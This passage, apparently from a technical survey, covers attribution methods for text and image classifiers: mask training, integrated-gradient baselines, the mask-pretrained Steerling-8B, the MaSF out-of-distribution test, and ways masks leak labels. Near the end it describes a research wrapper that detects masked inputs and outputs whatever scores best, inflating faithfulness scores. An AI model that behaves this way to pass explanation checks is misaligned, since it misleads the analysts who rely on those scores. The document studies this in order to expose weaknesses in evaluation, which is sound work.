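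Enguehard compared the variant with five other methods, including gradient times input and ordinary integrated gradients, but not with occlusion. His results are therefore better evidence for masking one word at a time than for integrating gradients. The integral would still be useful for finding how individual numbers in an embedding contribute, but analysts usually want scores for words.

All these measures depend on the removal function. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead test attribution methods on constructed cases where they know the right answer. They insert special tokens into training texts so that the tokens determine the label, confirm that the trained classifier relies on them, and check whether each method ranks them highest. The methods include integrated gradients with zero and mask baselines.

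Some popular configurations failed to find even the simplest shortcuts, and the researchers recommend repeating the test for each new task and model. But a planted token is unusually strong evidence, so a method that finds it may still do poorly when a prediction depends on many weak clues spread over a text.

### A language model pretrained with masks

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues extended the idea behind masked fine-tuning to pretraining. Their model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters. It trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests.

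Steerling-8B processes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each token can use information from every other token in its block and from earlier blocks, but not from later ones. This lets the model store its calculations for finished blocks, as autoregressive models do, while it fills in a new block.

During instruction tuning, Steerling-8B's developers mask tokens throughout the conversation, although the model is trained to predict only those in the final answer. They do this to keep masked requests in-distribution for attribution. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model whose method they adapted, masks only the answer at this stage and leaves the user's request intact. A model tuned that way could lose its ability to handle gaps in a request, as classifiers may in ordinary fine-tuning.

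High masking rates seem to have harmed the model's knowledge. The typical rate rose from 20% to 80% during pretraining. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to decline around the time the rate passed 50% and eventually fell about a quarter below its peak. The developers then continued training from the final checkpoint in two separate runs of ten billion tokens each. MMLU accuracy rose from 29.8% to 41.6% in the run with uniformly drawn masking rates, but fell to 28.0% in the run with rates centred on 80%. A masking schedule that covers every rate may therefore help the model's ordinary abilities as well as its attributions.

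After this second stage, the model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison can't isolate any loss in performance from mask training. Steerling-8B also routes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, which may itself reduce performance.

To explain an output token y, the developers use integrated gradients with the mask embedding as the baseline. In their notation, T_{xⁱ} is the embedding of input token i, ℓ_y is the logit of y, and S is the number of steps:

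$$\phi(x^i, y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(T_{x^i} - T_{\text{mask}}\big)^{\top}\nabla_{T^{(s)}}\,\ell_y,\qquad T^{(s)} = T_{\text{mask}} + \frac{s}{S}\big(T_{x^i} - T_{\text{mask}}\big)$$

This is the same kind of approximation as in the two-step example. The formula moves token i from the mask embedding to its real embedding, but it doesn't specify whether the other tokens stay fixed or move at the same time.

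If the other tokens stay in place, this is sequential integrated gradients, and with enough steps the score equals the drop in the logit when token i is masked, which is how the paper defines input attribution. If all the tokens move together, the scores can be quite different. Suppose a prompt mentions the answer twice, and either mention is enough to raise the logit by 1. Masking one mention changes nothing, so both get zero under the paper's definition. If we model this with the function F(a, b) = a + b − ab, moving both together gives each mention a score of 0.5. These scores may be more informative, but they don't predict the effect of masking one mention.

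Moving all the tokens together also requires a fully masked prompt as the baseline. Long prompts of this kind were probably rare in pretraining, because the developers say they draw a separate masking rate for each block. If the rates are uniform, a block of 64 tokens is fully masked once in 65 draws, and four consecutive blocks are all fully masked about once in 18 million. But in instruction tuning they draw one rate for the whole conversation, so a conversation of 256 tokens is fully masked once in 257 draws.

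The paper illustrates its input attributions with an example, but the four measures it uses to track interpretability all concern the concept layer. These include whether the layer detects the right concepts and how much of each logit passes through it. Good results on these measures therefore don't show that the scores for input tokens are faithful. Measuring comprehensiveness with the mask token, or checking whether the attributions identify a planted shortcut, would be a more relevant test.

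### Between the mask and the word

Madsen and colleagues argue that their baseline makes integrated gradients valid because the calculation runs "along a path of states the model was trained on". Training includes both ends of the path, but not the points between them. During training, each position holds either the mask embedding or a real token's embedding, so at a noise level of 0.5, about half the tokens are masked and the rest are intact. Halfway along the path of ordinary integrated gradients, every position holds an equal blend of the two embeddings.

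For a text with two words, the possible training inputs are the four corners of a square: both words masked, either one masked, or neither. The integrated gradients path runs diagonally from the fully masked corner to the unmasked one. For a text of n words, the path still touches only these two of the 2ⁿ corners.

When integrated gradients starts from mask embeddings, the division of credit between words can depend on model behavior that the training data left undetermined. For example, three models could compute ab, a²b and a⁹b, where a and b are how far each of two words has moved from the mask embedding (0) to its real embedding (1). All three output 1 when both words are present and 0 when either is masked, so they agree on every input that training could contain, and mask training can't distinguish between them. Yet integrated gradients gives the two words 0.5 each for ab, 0.667 and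 0.333 for a²b, and 0.9 and 0.1 for a⁹b.

Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the scores add up to 1 in all three models. Using more steps doesn't help either, since these are the exact values of the integrals. The sequential variant avoids the problem because it moves only one word at a time, and that word's total score depends only on the two ends of the path. In these examples, it gives both words a score of 1 in every model, the same as occlusion.

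The paper defines an intervention as valid only if the model has been trained on the altered states or explicitly regularised for them. Blended embeddings don't meet this standard, at least as the paper describes the training. The network may still respond smoothly to them, which would keep the error small, but that needs to be measured.

The same paper shows what can go wrong when a network's internal representations are changed in ways it was not trained on. To steer the model towards a topic, the developers added the direction for a concept to these representations. About a third of the concepts they tested did not become active at any strength, and the quality of the text fell. They attributed this to pretraining, which had not included such additions. After training that did include them, steering worked better, and in one controlled comparison the quality score rose from 0.989 to 1.139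 on a scale from 0 to 2. Although this result concerns hidden layers rather than input embeddings, it suggests that developers could also train on blends of masks and words if they wanted to use the whole integrated gradients path.

### Paths that stay close to real words

In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), Sanyal and Ren tried to avoid artificial embeddings by replacing the straight-line path with one that jumps between real words. These anchor words have embeddings near the route from the baseline to the input word.

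The method requires each number in an anchor's embedding to lie between the corresponding numbers for the baseline and the input word. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), the word is (1, −1) and a candidate anchor is (0.6, 0.2). The anchor's second number is out of range, so the method changes it to a value between 0 and −1. One selection rule picks the candidate that needs the smallest change, and another picks the one with the most numbers already in range. Either way, the adjusted point is usually no longer the embedding of a real word. Enguehard also argues that the range requirement is unnecessary, because a more general form of the integral allows paths that double back.

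Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the anchors can be unevenly spaced and far from the words at the two ends, which makes the approximation inaccurate. Their uniform version first places equally spaced points on the straight line, then looks for an anchor near each one. For BERT, this reduced the median error in the total from 110% to 15% on IMDB and from 44% to 26% on SST-2.

They also report better faithfulness scores than with either earlier method, but their version uses the mask baseline, while the original discretized method uses padding. Ordinary integrated gradients seems to have used padding in their tests too, since its comprehensiveness on SST-2 with DistilBERT was 0.248, almost the same as the 0.251 that Enguehard obtained with padding. The uniform version reached 0.389, but Enguehard got 0.445 from the ordinary straight path by starting at the mask token. The straight path with the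 mask baseline did better than the uniform version for all six combinations of model and film-review dataset that the two papers share. The papers used different samples of IMDB, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from the baseline.

Enguehard's own comparison supports the same conclusion. The original discretized method had higher comprehensiveness than the straight path on all nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was padding, but lower comprehensiveness on all nine when it was the mask token. Staying close to real words seems to have helped mainly when the baseline was poor.

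One reason may be that a sequence of real words isn't necessarily a plausible sentence. If each word in "The film was not good" passes through neighbouring words, an intermediate text could be ungrammatical or mean something else. The text as a whole may then be out-of-distribution even if each anchor is common in the training data.

If a model was trained at every masking rate, the path doesn't need blends or anchor words. The analyst can start from a fully masked text and reveal whole tokens one at a time in a random order, so every intermediate input has the same form as a training example. Averaging each token's effect over many orders estimates its Shapley value. For a 256-token prompt, each order takes 257 runs of the model.

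## Testing whether masked inputs are in distribution

Developers can test whether mask training has made masked inputs in-distribution, as it is meant to. The first check measures only the model's accuracy on a completely masked text. Later checks cover the model's internal embeddings, the balance of its predictions and the agreement between copies trained with different seeds.

### The fully masked input

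An ideal model outputs the class frequencies for a fully masked text, so its accuracy should at least match that of always guessing the most common class. Madsen and colleagues (2024) found that RoBERTa models scored below this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after masked fine-tuning.

A low score means the model favours the less common class when the text is empty. On BoolQ, the most common answer is correct 62% of the time, so a model that always gives the other answer scores 38%. The check is much weaker on balanced data such as SST-2, where the most common class makes up 51% of the test set and a model that always picks the other class still scores 49%.

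For several datasets, the researchers used macro F1, which averages a score over the classes, so a model that never predicts one of them scores lower. On the IMDB film reviews, always guessing one class gives a macro F1 of 33%, but random guessing gives about 50%. A model with arbitrary outputs could therefore beat the single-class baseline, so accuracy is the safer measure.

In BoolQ, the question also stays visible and may help predict the answer. A stricter baseline would be a model trained on the questions alone.

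Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, which attributions depend on. When only the class frequencies are available, a model that gives BoolQ's most common answer a probability of 0.99 is as accurate as one that gives it 0.62, but its cross-entropy loss is 1.76 rather than 0.66. The lowest loss possible in this case is 0.66, so comparing a model's loss with that value would reveal the overconfidence.

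### Comparing internal embeddings with MaSF

The fully masked text is only one of many possible masked inputs, and for most of the others nobody knows what accuracy to expect. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical test called MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, developed it for image classifiers. It compares the network's internal embeddings for a new input with those for a set of reference inputs. For text, it works as follows:

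1. Run the model on validation texts, masked in the same way as the training data. For each dimension of the embeddings in each layer, record the highest value over all positions in the text.
2. Do the same for the new masked text, and find where each value falls among the recorded ones. If 3% of the recorded values are lower, or 3% are higher, the p-value is 0.03.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer using Simes's method.
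4. Combine the results for the layers using Fisher's method.
5. Compare the combined score with the scores of the validation texts. This gives one p-value for the new text.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the new text comes from the same distribution as the reference texts. With hundreds of dimensions per layer, some p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance, so the test can't reject a text because of any one of them. Simes's method sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the one at rank i by N/i, and takes the smallest product:

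$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_i \; p_{(i)}\,\frac{N}{i}$$

For the p-values 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the calculation is:

| Rank | p-value | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

The result is 0.06, so the test doesn't reject at the 5% level, although two of the three p-values are below 0.05.

Fisher's method adds up the logarithms instead:

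$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

For the same three values, this gives 16.7. If the values were independent, a score that high would have a probability of 0.011, and the test would reject. Simes's method is better at detecting one very small p-value, and Fisher's is better at detecting several moderately small ones. The layers of a network are not independent, so MaSF compares each combined score with the scores of the reference data instead of using the textbook distribution for either method.

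Haroush and colleagues prove that the test wrongly flags in-distribution inputs no more often than the chosen rate, if the data for the last comparison played no part in training. They use training data for the earlier steps and separate validation data for the last. Madsen and colleagues use the validation data throughout, so each validation text is compared partly with itself and looks slightly more ordinary than a new text would. This should cause false alarms rather than missed out-of-distribution inputs. The effect matters mainly for small datasets such as CB, which has 50 validation texts.

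### What MaSF found

Madsen and colleagues ran the test on the masked texts from their faithfulness scoring, in which attribution methods choose the words to hide. They again used Simes's method to combine the p-values of all test texts into one. The test rarely rejected the masked texts as out of distribution after masked fine-tuning, but usually did after ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-base, one round of tests on all 16 datasets took about two hours on one graphics processor, excluding the time to compute attributions.

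BoolQ was an exception, because the ordinary model passed too. The researchers suspect that its training set of 7,542 examples was too small for the model to forget the mask token completely. Size alone seems a poor explanation, since MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, has only 2,934 examples and they don't list it as an exception. The two checks also seem to give different results on BoolQ, because ordinary models fell below the baseline on fully masked inputs in the paper's main results, which include BoolQ and MRPC.

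The opposite problem occurred on a few datasets, including the artificial stories of bAbI-2. Even after masked fine-tuning, MaSF rejected the fully masked stories, although the model performed as expected on them. The researchers attribute this to the reference data, which contains very few fully masked texts because the masking rates are sampled uniformly.

By a rough calculation, if a story has 100 tokens and half the validation texts are masked, about ten of the 2,000 validation texts are fully masked. Embeddings of fully masked texts are therefore rare in the reference data and get low p-values, even though the model would have seen about 800 fully masked stories over 20 epochs with 8,000 training examples. Recording a separate reference distribution for each masking rate would avoid this kind of false alarm.

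### Why passing is not proof

MaSF tests the null hypothesis that an input is in-distribution. If the test doesn't reject it, the input may be in-distribution, or the test may be too weak to detect the difference. Haroush and colleagues note that the test can lose power as it combines more embeddings that look normal. In a layer with 768 dimensions, Simes's method turns a single p-value of 0.0001 into 0.077 if the other dimensions are unremarkable, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis.

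Combining the p-values of many texts can hide problems in the same way. Haroush and colleagues count the new input among the reference inputs so that no p-value can be zero. With IMDB's 5,000 validation texts as the reference, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/5,001. At least 100 of the 25,000 test texts would need very low p-values before Simes's method could reject at the 5% level, so a few dozen badly distorted texts would go unnoticed.

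Passing the test is informative only if the model trained on inputs like those in the reference set. Suppose a developer takes a classifier that has never trained with masks and uses randomly masked validation texts as the reference. Randomly masked test texts should pass, because they come from the same distribution as the reference texts and the same network processes both. The classifier could still give absurd answers to all of them.

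Like the nearest-neighbour distance that Picard and colleagues used for images, MaSF measures how typical an input is for the network, not whether the prediction is right. Madsen and colleagues therefore advise reading MaSF results together with the model's performance.

### Changes in the balance of predictions

The next check looks at the predictions themselves. Sridhar and colleagues, who developed a correction for missingness bias called MCal, measure the bias by how much random removal changes the frequencies of the predicted classes. Let p_y be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class y, and q_y the share after removal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

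$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q_y \ln\frac{q_y}{p_y}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose a model splits its predictions 50/50 on complete inputs and 80/20 on masked ones. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.19$$

Sridhar and colleagues credit this measure to Jain and colleagues, who reported the entropy of the predicted classes, which measures how evenly the predictions are spread. If predictions on complete inputs are spread evenly, the divergence equals the fall in entropy, so the two measures agree. In the example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50.

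The measure is flawed because it counts only the top class. Suppose 60% of texts are positive and 40% negative, and an ideal model classifies every complete text correctly. On a fully masked text, it correctly gives "positive" a probability of 0.6. "Positive" is the top class every time, so the predictions shift from 60/40 to 100/0, a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. This unbiased model gets a worse score than the one whose predictions shifted from 50/50 to 80/20.

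The same thing happens with partial masking. If masking hides all the evidence in half the texts and none in the other half, the ideal model's predictions shift to 80/20, which gives a score of 0.09.

This makes published scores hard to interpret. After fine-tuning with each feature removed at random half the time, Sridhar and colleagues' models scored 0.0007 nats on brain scans but 0.17 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The second model may still be biased, or predicting one answer may be reasonable when too many words are missing. Sridhar and colleagues also report that the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a tree-based model, made the score worse on two tabular datasets. They suggest that it may make missingness bias worse, but the score could also be worse because XGBoost predicts the most common class more often, which may be reasonable when features are missing.

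Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting top classes would fix the flaw. For an ideal model and random masks, the average of p(y | x_S) over all inputs is p(y) at every masking rate. The fully masked text then contributes 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence is zero. This version is differentiable, so developers could train a model to minimize it directly. Sridhar and colleagues leave differentiable versions of their measure to future work. The fix doesn't apply to masks chosen by an attribution method, because removing the words that support one class should change the average.

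Even the corrected measure misses errors that cancel out. If a model swaps "positive" and "negative" on every masked text in a balanced dataset, the class frequencies stay the same and the score is zero. Developers should also track accuracy at each masking rate.

### Agreement between random seeds

Hase and colleagues argued for mask training on the grounds that the random seed can influence explanations when a model sees unfamiliar inputs. The most direct test is to train several copies of the model that differ only in their seeds and compare their outputs on the same masked inputs. If the copies agree on complete texts, any disagreement in their occlusion scores must come from the masked texts.

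In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured seed agreement for models with ordinary training. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers on top of a pretrained encoder. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four datasets, and considered only texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction.

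For each text, they compared the top 25% of tokens in the two explanations. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Two random lists would score about 14%. As a comparison, they also tested a model that kept the first classifier's encoder but had random, untrained weights in the layers above it. These are the averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset:

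| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers, similarity in % | Trained classifier and one with untrained top layers, similarity in % |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

A similarity of 65% means that the two lists share about 79% of their tokens, so the seed affects which words appear important. But unfamiliar baselines can't be the only cause, because the gradient method has no baseline and its similarity is still only 68%. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may contribute, since several words in a review can support the same prediction and each classifier may rely on different ones.

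The second column shows that explanations can be similar even when one model has not learned the task. With the gradient methods, a model with untrained top layers gave explanations about as similar as those of a second trained classifier, probably because the encoder was the same. KernelSHAP, which works by removing features, distinguished the two cases much better.

Other kinds of model show similar instability. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that credit-risk models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. These attributions were also gradients. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) varies the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately, since the explainer may also use random sampling. Across five networks trained on data from online courses, changing the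 model's seed caused large differences in feature importance, while changing the explainer's seed caused much smaller ones. Running the explainer twice on the same model takes little compute and shows how much of the disagreement comes from the explainer.

None of these studies compares how much explanations agree across seeds with and without mask training. Jain and colleagues came closer by testing a second seed, but they measured how quickly each explanation changed the prediction, not how much the explanations overlapped. The main benefit that Hase and colleagues expected from mask training therefore remains largely untested.

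An experiment could train, for example, five ordinary and five mask-trained copies of a model on the same data and measure how much the predicted probabilities vary between copies in each group. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 on complete texts and 0.15 on masked texts for the ordinary copies, but 0.02 and 0.03 for the mask-trained copies. Masking would then account for most of the ordinary copies' disagreement, and mask training would have removed most of it. If the standard deviation on masked texts were 0.15 in both groups, mask training would have failed to reduce the disagreement, even if the mask-trained copies appeared accurate. Researchers could compare attributions in the same way, using one removal function for both groups.

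High agreement between seeds may come from the model's design, which all the copies share. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared attributions on 24 datasets and found strong agreement between models of the same type. Agreement was much weaker between different types, such as tree-based and linear models, even when their predictions were identical. Adding a second architecture to the experiment would help, although two architectures may also learn to use different features.

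Copies can also agree because they have all learned to ignore the visible words. If every copy gives each masked review a 0.6 probability of being positive, they agree perfectly, but they are no more accurate than always guessing the most common class, even when only one word is masked.

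## Errors that remain after mask training

A mask-trained model can pass the checks on accuracy, internal embeddings and seed agreement and still give misleading attributions. Mask training makes the model treat a mask token as an unknown value in a random position. Errors remain when the analyst's masks aren't random, when an unknown value is the wrong baseline, or when the model processes complete inputs differently from masked ones.

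### What the pattern of masks reveals

To remove a whole object, an analyst usually masks it exactly. The masked area then has the object's outline, so a classifier may still recognise sunglasses, for example, from the shape of the mask.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether a mask's shape is a clue to the object it covers. They measured the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the object masked, then again after cutting the mask into four pieces and moving each piece to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask has almost the same area and colour, but its shape no longer helps the network identify the object.

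Accuracy should rise with the broken mask anyway, because parts of the object become visible. The researchers therefore compared how much it rose with grey or black paint and with layer masking, which keeps the covered region out of the network's calculations. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with paint. The researchers take this as a sign that the outline had already helped the network name the hidden object.

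The test was repeated on a ResNet-50 trained partly on images with areas filled in grey, a form of mask training. On average, this network handled painted images about as well as layer-masked ones, or better. But for sunglasses and megaliths, the rise was still smaller with paint than with layer masking. Such training doesn't normally cover objects along their outlines, so the network had little chance to learn to ignore a grey area shaped like sunglasses.

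Many sunglasses are black and many obelisks are grey, so the test can't fully separate the effect of a mask's shape from that of its colour. For example, a black mask in the shape of sunglasses looks like sunglasses. A learned mask embedding has no colour, so it might leak less information, but the experiment didn't include one.

This leak makes the hidden object look unimportant in an explanation. If covering the sunglasses hardly lowers the probability of "sunglasses", the analyst may conclude that the network relies on the face around them. Painting over an object can also cause the opposite error, making the background look less useful than it is. For example, when the bird was blacked out, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

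A simple check is to place sunglasses-shaped masks on photographs without sunglasses. If the probability of "sunglasses" rises, the model is using the outline as evidence. The same images could serve as training data, because an outline taken from an unrelated picture doesn't predict the label. Covering a larger rectangle also hides the outline, but it may hide the nose and ears that the analyst wanted to keep, and Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a rectangle may suggest a box or a crate.

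Even when every word of a text is masked, the number of mask tokens reveals the text's length to the model. Suppose 50% of all reviews in a training set are negative, but 70% of the long ones are. A well-trained model gives a fully masked long review a 0.70 probability of being negative. If the complete review gets 0.95, the Shapley values of its words add up to 0.25. They would add up to 0.45 if the baseline were the overall frequency of 0.50. The difference of 0.20 is the contribution of length, which is not attributed to any word.

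That isn't wrong if the model also uses length on complete reviews, but the word scores alone don't show it. Analysts can report the output for the fully masked text alongside the scores and compare that output across texts of different lengths.

The number of mask tokens can also narrow down what a single hidden word could be. Rare words often take up several tokens, so one mask token at the end of "The film was" rules out every word that takes up more than one. To hide this information, the model would have to be trained to accept one mask token for a word of any length.

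### Masks that encode the label

When an explanation method chooses the masks, their positions depend on the input and can themselves convey information. For example, an explainer might keep only the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. It would reduce "The film was wonderful" to "The" and "The film was dreadful" to "film". Neither word indicates sentiment, but a classifier trained together with this explainer can infer the label from the position of the visible word.

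| What the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" if it trained with this explainer | Probability of "positive" if it trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
| "The", then three mask tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| A mask token, "film", then two mask tokens | 0 | 0.5 |

Random masking leaves "The" as the only visible word equally often in positive and negative reviews. If the classes are balanced, the best output for that input is therefore 0.5, and the explainer can't use the word to signal the class.

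Jethani and colleagues proved in 2021 that joint training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each visible feature, the optimal explainer keeps at most one feature. The position of that feature can encode the label, so ten pixel positions are enough for ten digits. When the label is uncertain, the explainer can also encode probabilities by using more complicated patterns, of which a twenty-word input allows about a million.

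L2X's single-pixel explanations of digits were such a code. Another jointly trained method, built for comparison, kept few or no pixels for some images of 1s and 7s, so even an empty explanation can indicate the digit. On chest X-rays, L2X's own predictor detected an enlarged heart with 75.0% accuracy from the blocks L2X selected. EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, reached 54.0% with the same blocks, on data where about half the patients had the condition.

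Retraining a classifier on the altered inputs, as Hooker and colleagues did, wouldn't expose the problem. The new classifier would learn the code too.

Random masks seldom produce the subsets that an explainer picks. If a review has 20 words and every number of visible words is equally likely, a given pair of words is the only text visible in about one masked example in 4,000. If training instead hides each word independently with probability 0.5, the figure is about one in a million. Random pairs also tend to be words like "the" and "of", whereas an explainer picks words like "not" and "good". The model is therefore rarely trained on the inputs an explainer uses, and its accuracy on them can be poor.

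*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) raises the same objection to REAL-X, whose predictor has to work with any subset of features. Experiments by Jethani and colleagues provide weak evidence that this requirement has a drawback. On one artificial dataset, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE, although INVASE missed more of the relevant ones.

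A low score from EVAL-X could therefore mean that an explanation encodes the label in its choice of features, or only that the evaluator predicts poorly from that subset. One way to check is to train a separate model on a fixed set of positions and compare its accuracy with the evaluator's on that set. Because the set is the same for every input, the choice of positions can't reveal the label. Jethani and colleagues made this comparison and found similar accuracy, but training a separate model for each set is feasible for only a small number of sets.

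Ellinson and colleagues drop the fixed symbol and instead replace part of each feature's value with a random draw from the values the feature usually takes, so the predictor can't easily distinguish real features from drawn ones. To exploit a code, it would have to detect that a drawn value doesn't fit the others. They found no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features. But independent draws bring back the unlikely combinations of values that a mask token avoids.

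### Explanations that keep only one side of the evidence

Random masks prevent an explainer from encoding the label in the positions it masks, but it can also leak the label through the words it keeps. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built such an explainer in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, using only the model's predicted label. It selects the words in a film review that are most typical of that label in the training data and presents them as the explanation.

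EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on ten such words and 92.4% on a hundred, while the model reached 92.5% on complete reviews. The test therefore didn't flag the explanations, although they weren't based on how the model had reached its predictions. The selected words are, however, evidence for the label, and EVAL-X's score measures only that.

Ordinary attribution methods can have a milder version of this problem. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, point out that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients score features for one class at a time. Features that count against the class get low scores, so an explanation made of the top features leaves them out. In their hypothetical example, a patient's discharge summary includes the phrase "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission is 55%, but it appears to be 80% when the word "denies" is left out.

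If the scores are computed for the true label, the selected features can predict that label better than the whole input does, which inflates the results of removal tests. Using the model's predicted class instead prevents this on average, but for individual inputs the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

Mask training addresses only one of the two possible causes of a negative sufficiency score, such as LIME's on BoolQ. It makes the few visible words less likely to be an unfamiliar input to the model, but the explanation may still have left out the evidence for the other answer.

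The 2023 paper proposes choosing features that keep the whole output distribution close to the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the hospital example, the divergence between 55/45 and 80/20 is

$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.80} + 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.20} = 0.16$$

Omitting "denies" counts as a gain of 25 points under a readmission score but as an error of 0.16 under the divergence, so minimising the divergence favours keeping the word.

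### Unknown and absent

A mask token marks "not" in "The film was not good" as unknown, not as absent, so the word's importance depends on how often each possible word fills that gap. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 when the hidden word is "not" and 0.05 when it is a word like "very". If "not" fills the gap in 39% of such reviews, the ideal output for the masked review is

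$$0.39 \times 0.95 + 0.61 \times 0.05 = 0.40$$

This is the output in the earlier example, where "not" had an importance of 0.55. If the training data instead comes from a website where "not" fills this gap 80% of the time, the masked output rises to 0.77 and the importance of "not" falls to 0.18, although the model's outputs for both complete sentences stay the same. Deleting the word gives the same score whichever website the data comes from.

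A word can score low under a mask token just because the model can easily guess it from context. Someone who wants to know how much a negation changes the model's prediction should compare its outputs for the complete sentence with and without the negation.

In medical data, the absence of a signal may be the symptom. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, August 2025) gives the example of manometry, in which a catheter measures the pressure in the oesophagus while a patient swallows. Several diagnoses depend on a weak or missing contraction. With zeros as the baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the reading and zero, which is close to zero where the contraction is missing. The region that reveals the disorder therefore gets almost no credit.

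One proposed baseline is a healthy version of the same patient's recording. A variational autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs it, encodes the recording. The method then adjusts the code step by step until the classifier classifies the reconstruction as normal with high confidence. Integrated gradients runs from this reconstruction to the real recording, so the scores should concentrate on what distinguishes the patient from a healthy one.

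The researchers compared the scores with regions that mark the disease. The table gives the probability that a pixel inside the region scores higher than one outside it, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average over 50 random training examples | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
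| One healthy version | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Average over 50 healthy versions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The healthy baseline helped most on manometry, where missing signals matter most, although that result comes from only 80 recordings. On chest X-rays, a plain baseline of ones was slightly better than the healthy baseline. Geiger and colleagues report that the autoencoder sometimes failed to produce realistic healthy X-rays.

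Agreement with marked regions measures plausibility, so the table doesn't establish that the scores are faithful to the classifier. The method also relies on the classifier to determine when the baseline looks normal. If the classifier associates an irrelevant detail with health, the baseline will include that detail. This may be useful for explaining the classifier, but it means that "healthy" describes only how the classifier labels the baseline.

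Geiger and colleagues didn't test mask tokens. A mask token would avoid the confusion between zero pressure and a hidden reading, because it differs from every real value. But using one would still mean comparing the patient with everyone whose other readings look similar, many of whom may be ill. Suppose the model predicts a 0.95 probability of disease from the complete recording, 0.70 when the critical region is masked, and 0.05 from a healthy version. The region's importance is then 0.25 with the mask token and 0.90 with the healthy baseline.

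Values in medical records are often missing for a reason. Doctors test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, mainly when they suspect a heart problem. If one symbol stands for both "not tested" and "hidden by the analyst", the model may treat a masked high troponin value as a sign that no doctor suspected a heart problem, and lower its predicted risk too far. Using a separate symbol for hidden values, and hiding values at random during training, would let the model learn the difference.

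### The gap between masked and complete inputs

Accurate predictions on masked inputs don't prove that the model uses the same features on complete ones. Hsia and colleagues show how weak this connection can be by putting a BERT classifier inside a wrapper that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the words of an explanation, or has had those words removed. The wrapper sends complete texts to the original classifier and, for the other two kinds, outputs whatever confidence gives the best score.

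On film reviews, the predictions and explanations for complete texts stayed the same, while the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even the score for random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 for LIME without the wrapper. The detectors were right 85 to 94% of the time. Mask tokens would probably make detection easier, since ordinary text doesn't contain them.

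Someone would have to build this wrapper deliberately, and mask training penalises outputs as extreme as these when they don't match the labels. But it doesn't penalise a model for processing complete and masked inputs differently if it is accurate on both. In the small dataset with features A and B, a well-trained model could use A alone on complete inputs and switch to B when a mask hid A. A review classifier might use only the star rating when it is visible, and use the words only when a mask hides the rating. An analyst who sees its high accuracy on masked reviews may wrongly conclude that it also uses words like "wonderful" when the rating is visible.

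*Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a 2026 paper on recognising the intentions of drones, draws a similar distinction for a network's internal representations. It proves that a second model may be able to recover a property from a representation even though changing that property never changes the classifier's output. By this standard, evidence that the classifier uses a property has to come from an intervention.

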